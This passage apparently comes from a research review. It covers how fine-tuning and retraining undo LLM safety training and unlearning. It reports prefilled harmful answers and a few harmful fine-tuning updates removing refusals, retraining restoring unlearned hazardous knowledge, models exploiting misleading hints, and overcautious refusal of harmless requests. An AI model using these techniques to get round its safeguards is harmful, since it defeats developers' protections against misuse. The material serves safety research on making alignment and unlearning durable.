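Cue following could also reappear without further training. The models had trained only on cues placed before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the cue following. Training also weakened correct cues about as much as wrong ones, so the models had not learned to tell them apart. He and colleagues placed every hint before the question and always pointed it to a wrong option, so their exploit rates don't measure either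 problem.

To find what caused the remaining errors, Gupta and colleagues also tested a few attention heads, small components of the network that earlier work had found to carry a cue's influence to the answer. In each trained model, they replaced the output of these heads with the heads' output for the same question without a cue. This corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had therefore weakened the cue's effect, but the models still used the original mechanism to carry it.

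### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers found in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals, even when the new examples were harmless. The size of this effect depends on what else is in the training data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. Its answers to harmful requests then averaged 2.37 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Adding 150 randomly chosen safety examples to the training data reduced the average to 1.48, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 0.57.

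The choice of safety examples also mattered. With 150 refusal examples spread evenly over different kinds of harm, the average was 1.19. But Pham and colleagues found that too many safety examples could make the model refuse harmless requests.

More recent results are less consistent. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. They argue that earlier studies often chose the length and settings of fine-tuning arbitrarily, whereas someone adapting a model would choose those that made it best at the task. They therefore compared the versions with the highest task accuracy. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, classified as harmful.

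| Fine-tuning task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Harmless fine-tuning made some models less safe and others safer. Qwen3 4B, which started with by far the highest rate of harmful answers, improved on three of the four tasks. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovered. An experiment that stopped after one pass could have shown a loss of safety that longer training would have reversed.

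The two highest rates in the table are misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these harmless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text. A safety score means little if the model has stopped writing coherent answers, and high perplexity can reveal this.

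The choice of test could even reverse the conclusion. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and more on another. Llama 3.2 1B complied with a larger share of requests after the last training pass than after the first, but a smaller share of its answers were harmful. A model can comply safely, for instance by explaining the risks, so refusal rates and harmful-answer rates measure different things.

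A low exploit rate can also result from damage to the model. When He and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Qwen3-4B unlearn the cheating, the exploit rate fell to 0.6%, the lowest of any method. But the model then answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly, and its accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 39.5%.

The broad-misalignment test has a similar weakness. If a model replied to an ordinary question with unrelated program code, He and colleagues gave the answer 50 points, which is too high to count as misaligned. A model trained heavily on code could therefore appear less misaligned by writing code. This scoring rule cannot explain the result for PEARL, because PEARL's answers still averaged 87.5 points after training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, slightly above the original model's score before any such training.

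## Relearning of unlearned knowledge

Unlearning dangerous knowledge has to meet a higher standard than suppressing a bad tendency, because the developer wants to remove the facts themselves so that people who have the model's weights cannot recover them. In most tests so far, a little fine-tuning restored much of the supposedly removed knowledge. One recent method resisted relearning far better, but it is not yet clear how widely that result applies.

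### How the methods act

Most unlearning methods train on two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = λ_F × forget loss + λ_R × retain loss

The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent minimizes the log probability of the unwanted text, which has no lower limit, so training keeps changing the weights even after the model has stopped writing coherent sentences. Gradient difference adds a retain loss to the same forget loss to limit this damage.

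Preference-style methods adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO). One version marks a refusal such as "I don't know" as the better answer and the unwanted answer as the worse one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the unwanted answer. If that answer is now r times as probable as it was in the original model, the loss that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give for NPO in *Beyond forgetting* simplifies to

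NPO loss = (2 ÷ β) × ln(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a constant, often 0.1. The resulting push on the weights is 2rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ) times as strong as in gradient ascent. It starts at full strength, falls to 67% when the answer has become 1,000 times less probable, and to 18% when it has become 10 billion times less probable. NPO therefore does less damage if training goes on for too long.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the intermediate values h that the network computes at one layer:

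forget loss = ‖h − cu‖²

Here u is a random direction, fixed in advance, and c is a large number. When the model reads text from the forget set, the later layers receive something close to noise.

Dang and colleagues tested a variant of RMU that pushes a model's intermediate values in a chosen direction instead of a random one. They used a direction associated with truthful answers in Zephyr 7B, a small open model. The model's score on hazardous knowledge fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on a test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. A random direction lowered the hazardous knowledge score by about as much but left truthfulness almost unchanged. They conclude that this kind of unlearning may not truly erase knowledge, and warn that such models are not robust to attempts to recover it.

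### What WMDP and TOFU measure

The hazardous-knowledge score came from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its main parts are 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They cover knowledge that models pick up in pretraining, which is what developers would want to delete. Unlearning counts as successful if the score falls to about 25% while results on general tests such as MMLU barely change.

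TOFU uses biographies of invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on these biographies, then try to make it unlearn some of them. Because the facts are added by fine-tuning, it takes little compute to train a control model that was not trained on those facts.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, criticise TOFU because many of its questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess correctly half the time. They also criticise a scoring method, used in TOFU and several other tests, that counts how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order. If the correct answer is "The capital of France is Paris", then "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5. A model that still knows the fact can therefore score low because it words the answer differently.

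### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoided word matching by using multiple-choice questions, and they tested the model on facts that were not in its retraining data. Three of their datasets cover knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and 785 WMDP questions left after they removed overlapping ones. For MMLU, they retrained the model on four groups of subjects and tested it on a fifth.

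They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. In the main comparison, they kept the unlearning mild enough that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

Gradient difference and RMU clearly reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers reduced it less. After retraining on some of those facts, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on the held-back ones in all three datasets, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. For example, if the original model scored 80% on the held-back facts after the same retraining, the unlearned model would score at least 70%.

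Deeb and Roger also ran RMU on the event dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%. Retraining still recovered the dates, so the need to preserve other knowledge doesn't explain the failure. They then tried a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they searched widely for training settings that worked, its accuracy matched the original model's.

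Retraining on some hidden facts might fail to recover others if a model hides each fact separately instead of learning a general habit of withholding. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays while training only the lower half of its layers. They then trained only the upper half to hide some people's birthdays and keep giving other people's correctly. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and stayed at 82% on the rest. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other hidden birthdays to 83%.

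The recovery rates are slightly too high because Deeb and Roger chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on the test facts. Sampling error can also add or subtract up to about 5.5 points of accuracy. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a recovery of 88%. A failure to recover facts would be less conclusive than a recovery, because a method could hide different facts in different parts of the network.

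### Why newly added facts seem easier to delete

The fourth dataset, which paired invented people with random birth years, gave a different result. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on this information before unlearning it. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. That is not much better than guessing, so these two methods had left little for retraining to recover.

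Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. Jain and colleagues had found something similar when they recovered abilities that fine-tuning had hidden. If so, unlearning the birthdays meant undoing a recent, shallow change, whereas a fact from pretraining may be tied to much else the model learned. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, draw a related distinction between "untraining", which undoes the effect of particular training examples, and unlearning, which removes a whole concept or ability. They class TOFU as closer to untraining and WMDP as unlearning, so a method that does well on TOFU has passed the easier test.

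The gap may also arise because real facts are connected, so a model that has relearned the dates of some events might make better guesses about others. Deeb and Roger ruled this out for the birthdays with a control model that had never learned them and reached at most 31.2% after retraining. No such control exists for the real facts, because they were already in Llama's pretraining data. The facts were chosen to be independent, so connections between them are unlikely to explain most of the recovery, but they may explain some of it.

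Even a small overlap can change the result. In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

### A method that resisted relearning

Singh and colleagues developed JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forgotten material. It measures the gap between the model's probabilities P and the target Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

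JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more common measure of the gap between two distributions. Unlike KL, JSD has an upper limit. Its gradient is also much smaller early in training, when the model is unlikely to refuse. If the model gives the next token of the refusal a probability of q, the total size of the gradient on its output scores is 2(1 − q) under KL and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q) ÷ q) under JSD. For q = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. A large gradient at the start damages the model before the retain loss can counteract it, so using JSD lets JensUn train for longer with less harm.

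For their main tests, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The answers are names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess. The researchers asked each question in many ways and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. By this standard, Llama 3.2 3B originally knew 76% of the answers.

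The researchers then trained the unlearned models on other facts, either general knowledge or the retain set, which covers neighbouring topics such as other space missions and eruptions. The table shows the share of questions about the unlearned facts that the models could answer.

| Method and length of unlearning | After unlearning | After training on general knowledge | After training on neighbouring topics |
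|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 200 steps | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL divergence, 200 steps | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU, 200 steps | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Restoring unlearned knowledge did not always require closely related data. After unlearning with gradient difference, training on general knowledge restored almost as much as training on neighbouring topics, but after RMU or the shorter version of JensUn, only the neighbouring topics made much difference. Developers therefore can't rely on excluding an unlearned subject from later training data to keep it forgotten.

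In a harder test, the new training included some of the forgotten facts. After unlearning 20 questions about Salem with JensUn, Singh and colleagues trained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of them and tested it on the rest. It answered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 correctly. These samples are so small that 1 of 10 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, and 0 of 18 with a rate as high as 19%. In a larger version, the model was trained on two of the five topics and tested on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly at first and 9 of 60 (15%) after five times as much training, which is about a fifth of the original model's accuracy across all five topics.

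This is far from the 88% that Deeb and Roger found, and the unlearning method explains at least part of the difference. Every model in the table began as the same Llama model and unlearned the same questions, yet relearning on neighbouring topics restored 53% in one and 3% in another. Doubling the training time made JensUn much more durable but did not improve the durability of gradient difference.

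The data may have helped too, because Singh and colleagues deliberately chose obscure facts. The original model gave each token of the correct answers a typical probability of about 17%, compared with 59% for facts about celebrities. Weakly learned facts may be easier to unlearn, but gradient difference failed on the same facts, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation. The form of the test may matter more. Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice questions can reveal a memory too weak to produce the answer unprompted. They also retrained on 628 facts, while Singh and colleagues used at most 40 of the forgotten questions.

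Differences between models are harder to judge because the main relearning tests used a 3-billion-weight model in one case and an 8-billion-weight model in the other. Models can respond differently to the same method. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Qwen3-32B, 10 of them slightly raised its WMDP biology score.

Singh and colleagues report the partial Salem test only for JensUn, and they have no control model that was never trained on the facts. Their results are therefore evidence that the unlearning lasts, but they don't prove that the knowledge was removed. The decisive experiment would be to run JensUn on Deeb and Roger's datasets, or to apply the partial Salem test to the other methods.

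### Damage mistaken for robustness

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged it. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 documents from the forget set, using the same settings for each. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU subjects unrelated to the forgotten material.

| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
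|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Gradient ascent was the most robust method by relearning score alone, but it also reduced the model's general knowledge to near chance. The model failed the biology questions because it could hardly answer questions on any subject. RMU left general knowledge almost intact, and the model's biology score returned to within half a point of the original.

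A small gain from relearning can also mean that the unlearning method had not removed the knowledge. Align-then-Unlearn, for example, left the biology score at 69.8%, and relearning raised it to 70.5%.

The new training used text from the forget set, but 50 documents can hardly cover 1,273 questions, so most of the RMU model's recovery probably came from knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

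Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for damage inside the models. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the prediction error over a set of texts, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. Comparing these values F before and after unlearning gives a relative shift:

shift = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖

For RMU, the shift was 7.1% on the forgotten subjects, 6.0% on neighbouring material and 0.2% on general text. For gradient ascent, it was 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%. A large shift on general text may mean that apparent resistance comes from damage. Across the 11 models, larger shifts on the forgotten subjects tended to go with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65), so a large shift there does not show that the knowledge is gone.

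Severe damage to a model doesn't guarantee that unlearned knowledge stays lost. In Zephyr 7B, gradient ascent reduced the general knowledge score to 26.3%, but the same brief retraining raised the average score on the unlearned subjects by 16.5 points. The other damaged models might also recover with more retraining, since Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one amount of it.

This does not explain JensUn's resistance. A language model comparing general answers chose JensUn's over the original Llama's about half the time. On neighbouring topics, only 4.2% of 4,000 answers from JensUn models were refusals or broken text, although the share reached 9.0% for topics close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain.

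### Unlearned facts that return in a prompt

Some unlearned facts come back without any further training. Singh and colleagues asked each question about an unlearned fact in 15 phrasings, then repeated them with three answered questions from the retain set in front. These examples were about other events, so they could not supply the missing answer, but they could make the model more likely to answer.

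Compared with asking each question once, the full procedure raised an RMU model's score by 43 points and the original model's by 31, so asking once underestimates what any model knows. Most of the increase seems to come from the large number of attempts. In a longer run of RMU, the model answered 14% of the questions in at least one plain phrasing, 16% with the examples in front, and 19% when the two were combined, so the examples brought back a few facts that rephrasing had missed. JensUn stayed at 0% throughout.

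These results fit the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Examples can shift a model from withholding answers towards giving them, but they do little to recover facts that the model can no longer access.

### Classes that stay clustered

An image classifier can stop naming an unlearned class while its lower layers still place pictures of that class close together in feature space. Averaging the features of a few such pictures then gives the centre of the cluster, much like a prototype in a prototypical network. Researchers have found that these averages can restore the unlearned class, because unlearning changed the link between the features and the label but left the features grouped.

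This test also needs a control model that was never trained on the class, because features learned from other pictures often group pictures of a new class well.

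## Why suppressed behaviours can return quickly

Researchers disagree about why suppressed behaviours return quickly. The training that suppressed them may have changed only the opening words of an answer, added a small switch that turns off abilities without removing them, or moved the weights in just a few directions (the low-rank explanation). The model may also revert towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data (the elasticity explanation), or the safe answers may be too unlike the model's other writing to last. The table shows what each explanation predicts. Only the low-rank and elasticity explanations include explicit claims about model size.

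| Explanation | Examples needed for a return | Effect of model size | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment (opening words) | Few, if they change how answers begin | No prediction | The behaviour returns just as fast when the opening words are protected |
| Wrapper (a switch) | Few, however hard the ability was to learn | No prediction | The model relearns no faster than one that never had the ability |
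| Low-rank change (few directions) | Few, both to lose a behaviour and to restore it | None | Recovery requires changes in many directions |
| Elasticity (pull of pretraining) | Fewer if pretraining outweighs later training by more | Larger models revert faster | More safety training makes suppression last longer |
| Outliers (unnatural safe answers) | Fewer if the safe answers are less natural | No prediction | Natural safe answers disappear as fast as stock refusals |

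### The first words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training works largely by making a model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training usually continues to refuse once its answer has begun that way. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

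To find out how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches, Qi and colleagues gave the pretrained and safety-trained models the same harmful answers to read. At each token, they compared the two models' predictions for the next one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) ÷ Q(v))

P(v) is the safety-trained model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the pretrained model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5% and the pretrained model gives them 5% and 95%, D is 2.65. If the safety-trained model later gives 60% and 40% and the pretrained model gives 50% and 50%, D is 0.02.

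In both Llama and Gemma, the safety-trained model differed from its base version much more in the first few tokens of an answer than in later ones. When given the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it, and their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%. Ordinary training gives a model little practice in stopping partway through a harmful answer, because people who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never goes on to produce harmful text that would be penalised.

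The opening words also change most under further training. A safety-trained model's prediction error on harmful examples is largest at the first tokens, so these tokens produce the largest gradients. Six weight updates on such examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models.

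Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by penalising changes to the first five tokens strongly during fine-tuning, and changes to later tokens weakly. After training on harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Gemma's rate was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. This is good evidence that the opening words of an answer matter, but the penalty protects a model only when the developer controls the fine-tuning.

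In a second test, the researchers trained Llama to return to a refusal after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This training cut the model's rate of harmful answers from 57.0% to 4.5% when the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already written. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the safety training, although it did less damage in several cases. Shallow training therefore seems to explain only part of why suppressed behaviours return quickly.

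Safety training varies in depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. A model's recognition of harm may also go deeper than its refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of this recognition in the network's intermediate values grew clearer as a harmful answer went on, though they appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the evidence for shallow alignment as applying only to the models tested so far and calls the depth of safety training an open measurement question.

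The explanation also barely applies to unlearned facts when they are tested with multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter and there is no later text in which the knowledge could remain.

### A switch over intact abilities

Jain and colleagues propose that fine-tuning often leaves an ability intact and adds a small learned "wrapper" to it. If the pretrained model computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. In their counting task, f counts the letter a and g adds one. Recovery is quick because further training only has to undo g.

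Researchers looked for wrappers, small changes that fine-tuning adds on top of an original ability, in small trained models and in transformers whose abilities a program had written directly into the weights. In these controlled settings, a simple probe could still read the original answer from the network's intermediate values after fine-tuning. Removing a few weights or neurons could also make a model return to its original task and fail at the new one. When the original ability was only loosely related to the new task, the researchers could often locate the wrapper in the second half of the network.

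Several of the earlier experiments fit this account, as do password-locked models. Deeb and Roger hid birthdays by training only the upper layers of a model, and retraining it on some of the birthdays brought back the others. Consistency training weakened the effect of misleading cues but left in place the mechanism that carried them.

But training sometimes does more than add a wrapper around the old behaviour. When Jain and colleagues suppressed plot twists in stories, the models relearned them only modestly faster than a control model that had never seen any. Luo and colleagues, who studied an artificial grammar, found that the internal traces of dropped rules also faded after much longer training. The wrapper account may therefore describe short fine-tuning better than long fine-tuning.

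Refusal is probably more complicated than a single switch. Researchers have changed how often some models refuse by altering a small part of their internal activity. *EvalSafetyGap* counts this as causal evidence that refusal in those models has a modular mechanism. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes refusal as a multidimensional structure that fine-tuning gradually shifts and distorts.

### One safety example and low-rank change

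Models can regain lost safety as quickly as they can recover a suppressed behaviour. In *Safety at One Shot*, a 2026 paper from the ICLR machine learning conference, Zhang, He and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful examples and then on a single safe one. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered.

| Model | Originally | After harmful training | After one safety example |
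|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Other skills barely changed. Llama scored 97.3% on a database task after training that mixed the task with harmful examples, and 97.1% after further training on the safety example. The researchers had selected this example from 256 candidates, and the choice mattered. In Llama 2 7B, each of three general refusals reduced harmful answers from 95.2% to between 0.0% and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware reduced them only to 16.4%.

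*Safety at One Shot* explains the speed by the shape of the gradient. For each of the model's weight matrices, the gradient is also a matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into separate directions with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The first k directions hold this share of the gradient:

share = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (sum of all σ²)

If three directions have sizes 10, 3 and 1, the first accounts for 100 ÷ (100 + 9 + 1), or 91%, of the total squared size. In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the first 20 of thousands of possible directions accounted for 86–95% of the gradient from a safety example. Changing the weights along just 20 directions was enough to restore safety. This resembles the low intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues found for ordinary language tasks.

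However, any short text produces a low-rank gradient, whether or not it relates to safety, because each token contributes only one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They compared the weights before and after safety training and found the directions that had changed most. Keeping only the part of a later update along these directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part along random directions, whether the update came from mathematics problems or harmful examples. When the training data mixed both, removing these directions reduced both harmful answers and mathematics accuracy. A few directions can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, but they are not specific to safety.

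*Safety at One Shot* also derives an upper limit on the number of training steps, which grows in proportion to

r × (ℓ ÷ μ) × log(starting error ÷ target error)

Both errors are measured above the lowest achievable error. The effective rank r is roughly the number of directions in which the error curves strongly, ℓ limits how sharply it curves, and μ describes how steep the error remains as training approaches the minimum. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, but a larger model could still have a larger r. The proof assumes that r stays small and that training never reaches a flat region before the minimum. In practice, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all regained their safety within ten passes over the example. The 7-billion-weight model did so after 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

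The speed does not prove that the original safety training survived, because one example may be enough to teach a stock refusal even to a model that never had safety training. All three models in the table ended up safer than they started, so the example did more than restore what harmful training had hidden. Giving the same example to a pretrained model would be a suitable control.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, where they conclude that ordinary fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. They measured six models' prediction errors on individual texts before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of errors correlated at 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful content, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary instructions. But a correlation doesn't reflect changes that affect all texts equally. If every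 error on harmful content fell by half, the correlation would still be 1, although the model had become much more likely to produce such content.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to whatever they saw most of in training. They start from the equivalence between prediction and compression: a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They treat the model as a compressor for all its training data, with probabilities that are averages weighted by the amount of each kind:

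p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the amount of pretraining data, n₂ the amount of safety data and n₃ a small amount of new data, while p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities within each set. Adding new data makes the model fit both older sets less well. Ji and colleagues prove that when the safety set is smaller than the pretraining set, the fit to the safety data worsens about n₁ ÷ n₂ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. With a million pretraining texts and a thousand safety texts, it would worsen about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and call the effect elasticity.

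The proof assumes that the datasets are independent, that larger models can capture longer patterns, and that a few texts are very common while most are rare. Ji and colleagues consider this last assumption, a Pareto distribution, the main theoretical limitation. The formula also ignores the order in which the model is trained on the datasets. Taken literally, it implies that a thousand safety texts would hardly affect a model already trained on a million others, yet safety training at the end of the process changes behaviour considerably.

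To test elasticity, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets. On safety data, the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 compared with 0.2327. The two directions also used different answers, so some of the difference may arise because one set was easier to predict.

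In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe, which they call rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes rebound to safety training moving a model further from its stable pretrained state, which strengthens the pull back towards that state. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the initial decline was faster in larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

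Other experiments contradict the idea that more suppression makes behaviours return faster. Doubling the length of unlearning with the JensUn method made the forgetting much more durable, and using more locking data made password locks harder to undo. In Gupta and colleagues' work on misleading cues, most of the apparent relapse also occurred in the original models, which had no consistency training to rebound from. Rebound may be real in the models Ji and colleagues tested, but it is not a general rule.

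### Safe answers that don't fit in

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the answers that developers use for safety training. About half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in only about 1% of answers. The paper calls such refusals an outlier mode because they are unlikely given how the model usually writes and hardly depend on the request.

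Llama 3 8B learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. Both produced large gradients in the model's output layer: 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, compared with 7.3 for natural safe answers that explained why a particular request was harmful. The large gradients make it more plausible that the single example in *Safety at One Shot* taught refusal from scratch.

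*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compared how well two kinds of safe answers survive further training. It trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, pairing the harmful requests with either fixed refusals or natural safe answers. It then trained the models on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives their rates of harmful answers.

| Model and type of safe answer | After safety training | After further training | Increase in points |
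|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B, fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

Models trained on natural answers were safer than those trained on fixed answers both before and after further training, but only Llama clearly lost less safety during that training. Mistral lost almost as much with natural answers as with fixed ones, and Qwen lost slightly more. Much of the final advantage therefore existed before further training began.

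The paper also measured the perplexity of the safe answers under the original model. Within each of the three settings, higher perplexity tended to go with a greater loss of safety (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but across all settings combined the correlation was only 0.28. The paper describes perplexity as a rough screening measure, not a cause of forgetting. All of these models had 7 or 8 billion weights, so the results don't show whether model size matters.

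### Which explanations are compatible

The shallow, wrapper and outlier accounts can all be true of the same model. For example, a wrapper could act mainly on the first words of an answer, producing a stock refusal. The prior-reweighting account of in-context learning is also compatible, since a wrapper could make the suppressed behaviour less probable. The low-rank account concerns how small the necessary weight change can be, so it is compatible with each of these.

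Their practical advice can still conflict. If shallowness were the main problem, training a model to refuse later in an answer should make fixed refusals last. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tested this using Qi and colleagues' method. After further training, the three models gave harmful answers 76–85% of the time, compared with 75–87% when they had been taught ordinary fixed refusals. Training the models to refuse later in an answer therefore did almost nothing to make refusals last when those refusals were unnatural.

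Elasticity is harder to reconcile with the results on low-rank change. It implies that returning to pretrained behaviour should be easier than restoring safety, yet Llama 2 7B Chat lost most of its safety in six updates and regained it in at most ten. The comparison is rough, because each update that removed safety used many examples, while the updates that restored it reused one. The two accounts also differ on model size. Ji and colleagues found that larger models reverted faster, up to 7 billion weights, while *Safety at One Shot* found that size had no effect on restoration from 7 to 70 billion. These findings could both be correct, since they concern opposite changes and almost entirely different sizes. Testing the two accounts would require counting the examples needed to lose and regain the same behaviour across one family of models.

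Unlearned facts help narrow down the explanations further. Training on one refusal can restore refusals in general because the same answer suits many requests, but training on one fact can't teach a model unrelated facts. Deeb and Roger recovered most of one set of unlearned facts by retraining on another set, so something shared must have been hiding both, as the wrapper account predicts. Recovery was far lower in a similar test of JensUn, so either that method left no shared mechanism or the retraining was too limited to undo it.

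## Where human few-shot learning is a poor comparison

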